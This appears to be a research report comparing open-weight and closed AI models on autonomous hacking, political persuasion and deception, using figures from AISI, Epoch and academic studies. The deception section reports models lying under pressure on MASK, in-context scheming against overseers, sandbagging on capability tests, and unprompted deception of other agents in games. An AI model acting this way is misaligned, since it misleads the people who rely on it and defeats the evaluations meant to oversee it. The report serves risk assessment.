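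UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

### GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, improved most at exploitation, where K3 had been weakest. When Z.ai released it in August, the company said that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected during post-training. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. If that held for ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score at least 43%, slightly above GPT-5.5 but below Mythos Preview.

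Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, the security version of its capabilities index, puts GLM-5.3 in almost the same place. GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview, also released in April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Epoch AI warns that some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the 2-point gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 may not reflect a real difference in ability.

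*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) derives its estimate from these scores. It counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. GLM-5.3 was released about five months after GPT-5.4, which it beat, and about four months after GPT-5.5, which it did not beat. Epoch AI's result is thus consistent with AISI's 4 to 7 months. For a defender in October, the 6-7 month figure is the age of the abilities in the best downloadable model, while the gap of four to five months between releases measures how quickly Z.ai had followed.

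Later that month, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could also build working exploits for Firefox. K3's failure in July therefore did not reflect a limit on open-weight models in general. The result does not show how many of the V8 flaws GLM-5.3 could exploit, because ExploitBench is a different test on a different browser.

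### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the harder ranges

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes three of them. Doing Life is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker ways of logging in disabled. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside without a password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately exposed. The machines there have current patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges.

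Zero Energy, the hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI put none into Zero Energy.

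In December AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Both models had the same tools and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 completed it in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average. K3.1 Pro also completed Doing Life Advanced in 1 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Neither model completed Zero Energy in 12 attempts.

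Ten attempts per model are too few to show whether K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 is better at Doing Life. K3.1 Pro succeeded 3 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. Mythos 5 succeeded twice, which gives an interval of about 3% to 56%. AISI's conclusion that the two are comparable is reasonable, but the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

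The difference between models on Zero Energy is too large to be chance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74%, while 12 failures imply a rate of at most 26%.

The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. So K3.1 Pro, the closed model most comparable to it and a slightly newer closed model all failed this test.

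Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake gave the Astra models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Their results are therefore better evidence that they can take over a hardened network from within than that they can break in from outside.

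### Where the models cluster

The gap between open and closed models is smallest on easy and medium-difficulty tasks and largest on the hardest exploits and longest attacks. In July, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older than itself on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it matched only even older ones. K3 could crash V8 but never take it over. In December, K3.1 Pro kept up with Mythos 5 on networks with a planted weakness, but only the Astra models could take over the network without one.

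Some of this clustering would appear even if open-weight models were not catching up, because two models of quite different ability can both score close to 100% on easy tasks. Equal scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally able.

The tasks that distinguish stronger models from weaker ones also change quickly. No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, and an open-weight model completed it in July. The Astra models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it, although AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

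For many attackers, a model's rank matters less than whether it can do the job. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, says that cheaper models, including GLM-5.2, are "crossing a certain threshold" of usefulness more than they are catching up with the frontier. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that such models had struggled with moderately complex tasks in XBOW's tests six months earlier, but that by August most of the models could complete them. Users can also run these models for longer because they cost less, which sometimes lets them overtake a stronger model. XBOW sells security testing and so has an interest in the subject, but its account fits the progress that AISI measured on the ranges.

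XBOW's results also show that the ranking of the best models depends on what they are attacking. XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them, even though it had the best ExploitBench score in CAISI's July comparison. The difference may come from the kind of software tested. In XBOW's tests of web applications, access to the running site mattered a great deal, whereas ExploitBench gives the model one program and the patch for a known flaw.

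### A steady lag and a rising level

The table lists the 2026 comparisons that can be expressed as the number of months between the release of the closed model and that of the open-weight one.

| Open-weight model | Release | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | The Last Ones | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 |
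| GLM-5.2 | June | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Combined security benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July | The Last Ones (average step) | Opus 4.6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Cyber ECI | GPT-5.4 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 4.5 |

These figures show no clear trend between April and October. The lag on ranges alone seems to fall from more than seven months for V4-Pro to four and a half months for K3.1 Pro, but the ranges changed between the two tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July, which seems right.

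The lag for K3.1 Pro could easily be a month or two longer. Moonshot offered the model through its own service in October but did not publish the weights until November, which brings the lag to five months or more. The estimate also depends on comparing K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in security tests. If K3.1 Pro is closer to April's Mythos Preview, the lag is at least six months.

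The lag between closed and open-weight models probably shrank between 2025 and early 2026. AISI estimated it at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months for those it tested in July 2026. Because both estimates come from AISI, they are easier to compare than figures from different testers. However, AISI has not published the 2025 results in detail, and the two ranges overlap, so the size of any decline is unclear.

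The improvement in open-weight models is much clearer. Until April 2026, no model, open or closed, had completed The Last Ones, a test on a small, weakly defended network. By November, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model that sometimes completes an attack on a network with antivirus software and basic hardening.

In July AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and K3's results on exploits that month suggested that they might need longer. K3.1 Pro has now reproduced much of that progress on the ranges. GLM-5.3's index score and Firefox exploits suggest similar progress in exploit development, but the evidence there is less complete because AISI's December comparison did not test it.

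No open-weight model has yet taken over a network like Zero Energy, so nobody can measure the lag for that task. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the closed frontier of December 2026 sometime in 2027, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). That would fit a lag of four to seven months, but the forecast depends on open-weight developers repeating this jump as quickly as the last one.

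### Ranges without defenders

None of these simulated networks has security staff to investigate alerts or shut the intruder out, though Doing Life has antivirus software and Zero Energy has automated security controls. As Thesis9 points out, the Zero Energy results therefore don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

The lack of defenders also makes low success rates look more useful to an attacker than they may be. On a range, a failed attempt uses up only tokens. If K3.1 Pro's true success rate on Doing Life is 30%, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Even a 10% rate gives a 65% chance. At a company, alert staff might close the way in after the first failure, which would prevent the later attempts.

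This probably makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded company, but its effect on the lag is harder to judge. If open-weight and closed models are equally likely to be detected, the lag stays about the same. If the newest closed models are also better at avoiding detection, open-weight models are further behind against guarded networks than the ranges suggest. None of the comparisons in the table tests whether closed models have this advantage.

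Ranges can also understate what a model can do. AISI describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems, so a model has less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, which should show how much the configuration mistake helped.

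Zero Energy also has no real users, so a model attacking it cannot trick an employee into giving up a password. This is a common way to break into real companies, and it depends more on persuasion than on technical skill.

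## Persuasion: how close cheaper and open models come to the best

Testing persuasion requires human participants, often thousands of them, while hacking can be tested on a simulated network. Researchers have therefore compared open and closed models far less often on persuasion than on hacking. Their results suggest that cheaper models trail the best ones by less in persuasion than in hacking, and that finding people who will listen is a bigger obstacle than the choice of model.

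### How experiments measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to talk with a model that argues for the statement or to join a control group, which might chat about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for their initial ratings. If the first group averages 58 at the end and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. The control group is necessary because some people would change their rating anyway.

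Results from different studies are comparable only when they use the same scale, and an effect of 8 points on a scale does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of one conversation in three ways: a shift of half a point on a five-point scale, which is about 12 points out of 100; a rise of 21 percentage points in the share of people on the chatbot's side of one question; and 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

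### Model size and single messages

Much of the evidence comes from a group led by Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and AISI. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues. Each of the 25,982 American participants read one of these messages, one written by a person, or nothing, and then gave their opinion. The researchers gave the open-weight models the same basic training in following instructions and compared them with two leading closed models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

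A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose by about 2.9 points with each tenfold increase in parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm), so going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds as much persuasion as going from 70 billion to 700 billion.

That curve alone would put a 300-billion-parameter model, the size the researchers assumed for the closed models, 4.7 points ahead of a 7-billion-parameter one. Yet when they compared the models directly, the open-weight Qwen1.5-7B was not significantly less persuasive than either closed model. The likely explanation is that the smallest models often failed at the task, writing messages that were incoherent, off topic or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasion. The closed models already had perfect scores for completing the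 task, so extra size could not improve their scores. With only 30 messages per model, however, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points in persuasion.

### Scale, post-training, prompts and personalisation

Models have more room to improve at persuasion in conversation than in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

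The models ranged from an open-weight Qwen with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers estimated separately how much each of several changes added:

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to closed models | 0.6 |
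| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw predictor of text into an assistant. When the researchers gave open-weight models identical post-training, the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no clear difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which probably took five times as much computation to train, moved them by 10.5, and Grok 3, which probably took twelve times as much, by 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, presumably the same size as the March one, moved them by 8.6. In a head-to-head test, the newer version of GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 that the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

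The researchers also tested eight prompts. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques from the literature on political persuasion, did worse than the plain instruction. Personalisation, one of the most common fears about AI propaganda, never added more than a point. The methods tested included giving a model the participant's stated views and training it on their age, gender and politics.

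The successful changes all led the models to make more checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### Training small open models to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two post-training methods to make a small and a large Llama model more persuasive. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect. Using a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind, worked much better. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction.

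With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computation to train. The closed models gained less from the reward model, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

However, the reward model used to train the small model was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with real people. Somebody working only with open weights would need a different model to train as the reward model, which should be easy to find by now, and a similar set of conversations, which would be harder to get. At £12 an hour, a usual rate for such participants, that many nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. A government or a large campaign could afford this, but most individuals could not. AISI does not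 share transcripts from its persuasion studies, partly because anyone who had them and the measured changes in opinion could use them to train persuasive models.

The result also shows a small model catching up with an older closed one. The March 2025 GPT-4o was still nearly 3 points ahead.

### The cost in accuracy

Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points. GPT-4o with OpenAI's newer post-training was 12.5 points less accurate than the earlier version. Asking that newer version to use facts in its arguments lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

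The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama to make up information, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims.

Rewarding a model only for changing listeners' minds may encourage dishonesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models trained this way used more false information and misrepresented evidence more often, especially when the listener started out sceptical. The listeners appear to have been simulated, so the study is evidence of what models learn to do, not of what works on people.

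Developers can limit a model's ability to promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Several leading models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Prompting the models to use only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Users of open-weight models can choose whether to keep either protection.

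### The best closed models against human experts

By 2026 the best closed models had become more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models with several groups of human persuaders, who could win up to £1,000. The models beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

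The models' advantage came from how much they wrote and how fast. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed professional fundraisers when real money was involved. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

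These experiments did not test any open-weight models. But if the advantage comes mainly from writing many relevant claims quickly, open-weight models should have much of it too, because they also write far faster than people.

### Open and closed models compared directly

The most direct comparison from 2026 is a pilot for the study by Velez and colleagues. They assigned 1,000 people to a neutral conversation or to one in which an AI model argued against their view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). The model was either DeepSeek V3.2, which is open-weight, or Claude Sonnet 5, which is closed. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, so DeepSeek's effect was a little over two-thirds of Claude's.

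Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the measured gap. The set-up also favoured Claude, which ran with extended reasoning on, while DeepSeek ran with reasoning off. In a separate check with simulated conversations, DeepSeek argued its assigned side in 45 of 60 cases and Claude in 53. Some of the gap may therefore come from DeepSeek following instructions less reliably, which also held back the smallest models in 2024.

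This shows the score gap between two models, but not how many months open models lag behind closed ones. To measure that, researchers would have to test several generations of both in the same experiment.

### Why persuasion may spread faster than hacking

Developers of open-weight models usually have less computation than the leading closed developers, but this seems to matter little for persuasion. If training with a tenth of the computation reduces a model's effect by 1.6 points, a model that would have moved people by 12 points still moves them by more than 10. A moderately less capable model loses only a proportionate share of its persuasive effect, whereas in hacking the same difference can decide whether an attack works at all. Kimi K3, for example, scored points on ExploitBench but never took control of its target.

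Much of the remaining improvement is also easy to copy. Anyone can tell a model to use more facts, and training a reward model takes far less computation than training a larger chatbot. General post-training, which every open-weight developer does anyway, probably also contributes.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), however, concludes that gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. It tested seven closed models on 19,145 people. In the first of its two experiments, conversations with the models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no significant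 difference between an older Claude model and human campaign material. If persuasiveness does rise with general ability, open-weight models should trail closed ones in persuasion by about as long as they do in other skills.

General ability can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge, yet it was the least persuasive of the companies' models overall. Claude was the most persuasive. The prompt to use facts, which had worked well in the British experiments, reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. A method that works for one model may not work for another, so copying the best closed model could take more trial and error than the British results suggest.

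The biggest gain in the British experiments also came from OpenAI's post-training, and OpenAI has not published the method. On balance, open-weight models probably reach most of the frontier's persuasive power sooner than they reach its hacking ability. This conclusion rests more on how persuasion works than on any measured lag, and the best evidence on scale comes from models that are now well over a year old.

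### Reach, attention and lasting effect

All of these experiments paid people to have the conversation. To test persuasion during ordinary use, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot for one group began arguing against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants could choose their model, but DeepSeek V3.2 was the default and only 28% ever used Claude during the treatment period, so the study largely tested an open-weight model.

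Eight weeks of this moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single open attempt at persuasion. The shift was about 1 percentage point on the yes-or-no version of the question. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics.

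The argument's rarity was only part of the problem, because even among people who received it, the estimated effect was just 0.068. A passing mention was much weaker than a full discussion, with a median of 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

How much a chat shifts opinion also depends on the topic. Few Americans have firm views on basic income. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments during a US election in which a six-minute chat moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, about a third of the shift on basic income.

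A less persuasive model can make up the difference by reaching more people. Based on the pilot's figures, a campaign using DeepSeek would need about 45% more conversations than one using Claude to produce the same total change in opinion. The cost of running the model is unlikely to prevent those extra conversations, but a shortage of willing listeners might. The company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience, whereas someone who downloads a model has to find one, often on platforms that try to block bots.

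Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong experimental results have not carried over to the real world. The field experiment supports this, at least for covert persuasion. But a hidden campaign that shifted opinion by one point, which could decide a close election, would be very hard to detect from outside, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it might seem.

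The effects of persuasion mostly fade. In the British conversation study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also disappeared. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the change last, but a cheap model would be well suited to holding such conversations with the same people for months.

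## Deception: ability, propensity and how each spreads

Deception depends on the target believing something false, as in a phishing email, whereas persuasion can use only true statements. Scammers already use chatbots to write phishing emails, and models sometimes mislead people or other models without being asked to. In the few tests that include both open-weight and closed models, the two groups deceive about equally often, and rates differ much more between companies than between the two groups. None of these tests measures the lag between closed and open-weight models in months.

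### Fraud, ability and propensity

A model's usefulness for fraud, phishing and impersonation depends on how well it can deceive and whether it complies with such requests. Its propensity to deceive unprompted matters mainly for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Ability matters there too, because the model would have to mislead its supervisors without being noticed.

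It is unclear whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues left that risk out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it more than closed release does.

### Phishing and fraud trials

In a phishing trial, researchers send people emails containing a harmless tracked link and count the clicks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reported click rates of 30 to 44% for emails written by GPT, and 69 to 79% for emails that people designed using a set of rules for exploiting human biases.

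In another trial a year later, that difference had disappeared. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities. A GPT-4o agent searched the web for information about each target, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personalized email. 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email.

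Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could be from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas Claude wrote a separate one for each person. The trial is therefore better evidence of what automated personalisation can do than of how well Claude writes. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, appeared in June 2026, but its results still come from closed 2024 models.

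The largest trial of personalised phishing used open-weight models (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). The team sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. The team ran models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma on its own machines, for about $0.03 per email. For comparison, a phishing researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 personalised emails.

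| Type of email | Writer | Delivered | Click rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Local open-weight models | 3,177 | 10.0 |
| Personalised | Phishing researcher | 99 | 24.2 |
| Generic | GPT-4o | 1,735 | 3.7 |
| Generic | Human | 1,918 | 4.1 |

Czybik and colleagues probably overestimate the effect of personalisation when they conclude that it almost tripled the click rate. Only employees with information about them online could receive a personalised email, and these employees were also more likely to click on generic ones. Their click rate on generic emails was about 6% on average, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups, and personalisation came closer to doubling that rate.

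Claude matched human experts in 2024. The German trial doesn't establish whether open-weight models had done so by 2026, because the employees had received a warning about phishing a week before and the human expert wrote each email individually. The small local models struggled to write well-structured emails, so the researchers first trained them on invented examples from GPT-4o, a closed model. No closed model wrote personalised emails in this trial, so there is no closed-model result to compare with the 10%.

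Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent emails written by open-weight and closed models to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them clicked on a link. Emails from Meta's models got 8 clicks out of 91, Grok's 3 out of 83 and Claude's 1 out of 22. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 got none. Meta's and DeepSeek's models, which were open-weight at the time, had a combined click rate of 6%, and the closed models had 3%. With so few clicks, that difference could easily be chance. Even DeepSeek's 40 emails would get no clicks about one time in six if their true click rate were the overall 4.5%.

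The same study tested whether six models would write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Two other closed models, Gemini and Grok, and two open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek, each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories. Being closed did not guarantee that a model would refuse, though the developer of a closed model can still ban the user.

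Longer scams depend on trust, and closed models from early 2025 could already build it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, unaware that one was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) agreed to the AI's request and four (18%) to the human's. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, which could have affected the results.

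The researchers also interviewed 34 insiders from romance-scam operations, all of whom said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That fear makes sense for a hosted service, but a downloaded model need not send its conversations to anyone. Cost was the main obstacle to fully automating the scams, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an API. Cheap open-weight models could make automation cheaper than those workers, even if the models were no better at deceiving people.

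### Deceiving when there is a reason to

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. A false answer can be an honest mistake, so the researchers first establish what the model believes. They ask it several times, in neutral terms, about a fact such as the US poverty rate. In a separate conversation, they give it a reason to misstate that fact, for example by asking for a press statement that would look better with a different number. The model has lied if its statement contradicts the answer it consistently gave to the neutral questions. Evasions and omissions don't count as lies.

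The full benchmark has 1,500 such cases. These are the rates for ten leading models of early 2025:

| Model | Weights when tested | Cases in which it lied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | Closed | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 53.5 |
| o3-mini | Closed | 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 44.5 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | Closed | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 33.4 |
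| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 28.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 26.6 |

The open-weight models lied in 41% of cases on average and the closed ones in 44%, but the rates vary far more than that within each group. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, yet R1 lied 11 percentage points less often, which suggests that post-training has a large effect.

Later monitoring found similar results. Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation that wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, tracks models from 15 developers. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that only four models scored above 80 out of 100 for honesty on MASK and that 30% scored below 50. Across all its safety tests, open-weight and closed models generally scored about the same. AI Safety in China (2026) reports that Concordia's risk indices had risen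 severalfold by July 2026, but the indices cover several dangers and could have risen without any change in honesty.

MASK measures how readily a model lies, but gives little information about how well it lies. *In-context scheming*, where a model works out for itself that misleading its overseers would serve its goal, takes more skill than misstating a number. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave models a goal and put them in situations where scheming would help them reach it. Five models schemed in at least some of the tests, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Open-weight models therefore had this ability, at least in a basic form, when researchers first tested for it systematically.

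Sandbagging can also be tested as a skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Shanghai AI Laboratory measured models' normal scores on a general knowledge exam, then told them to aim for a particular lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more successful at faking a lower score, and several closed models showed this ability to a marked degree. The ability is therefore a greater concern for evaluators as models improve. For deception and scheming overall, the laboratory's 2025 paper of the same title (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) placed most models in its "green zone" and some reasoning models in its "yellow zone", which serves as an early warning.

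Making a model deceive more often doesn't necessarily make it better at deceiving. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competed in simulated bidding. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, the deception score for GPT-5's bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but GPT-5 did not win more often.

### Deceiving without being asked

The best recent comparison of unprompted deception is *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), a game in which four AI agents chose between four rooms. Three rooms contained food, worth 2 points to an agent alone or 1 point each to two agents that shared. The fourth, the "death room", cost a point. The researchers told one agent which room that was and said that this knowledge was secret. They told all the agents to maximise their scores, but did not tell any of them to deceive. The informed agent could win either by keeping quiet or by warning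 the others and agreeing on who would go where.

Each of eight models played the informed agent in 49 games. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived the other agents in every game, GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 59% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. The overall average of 73% implies that GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest OpenAI model, did so in about half. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model, deceived in 78% of games (95% confidence interval about 64% to 87%), less often than four of the closed models and more often than the other three.

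These rates depend on a broad definition of deception that includes silence. Grok 4.6 mostly said nothing or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room. The Claude models more often proposed the death room to another agent. Casey and colleagues classified only one of the 392 games as involving false statements, so a test that counts only explicit lies, as MASK does, would have found almost no deception.

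When the researchers told every agent that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one, deception by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 90% to zero and GLM-5.2 almost stopped deceiving. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived in most games. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially reduced deception only by Opus 5, which still deceived in 76% of games.

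*When Agents Lie* (2026) also found that how often models break promises depends heavily on the situation. Models promised to make certain moves in six games and could then break their word. GPT-5.2 broke its promises in 97% of trials of a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but in only 15% of trials of a coordination game. The open-weight Llama broke its promises in 98% of the restaurant trials. Yet the Llama agents earned about 3 points on average and the GPT agents 2, because all the GPT agents settled on the same selfish choice and gained nothing from it.

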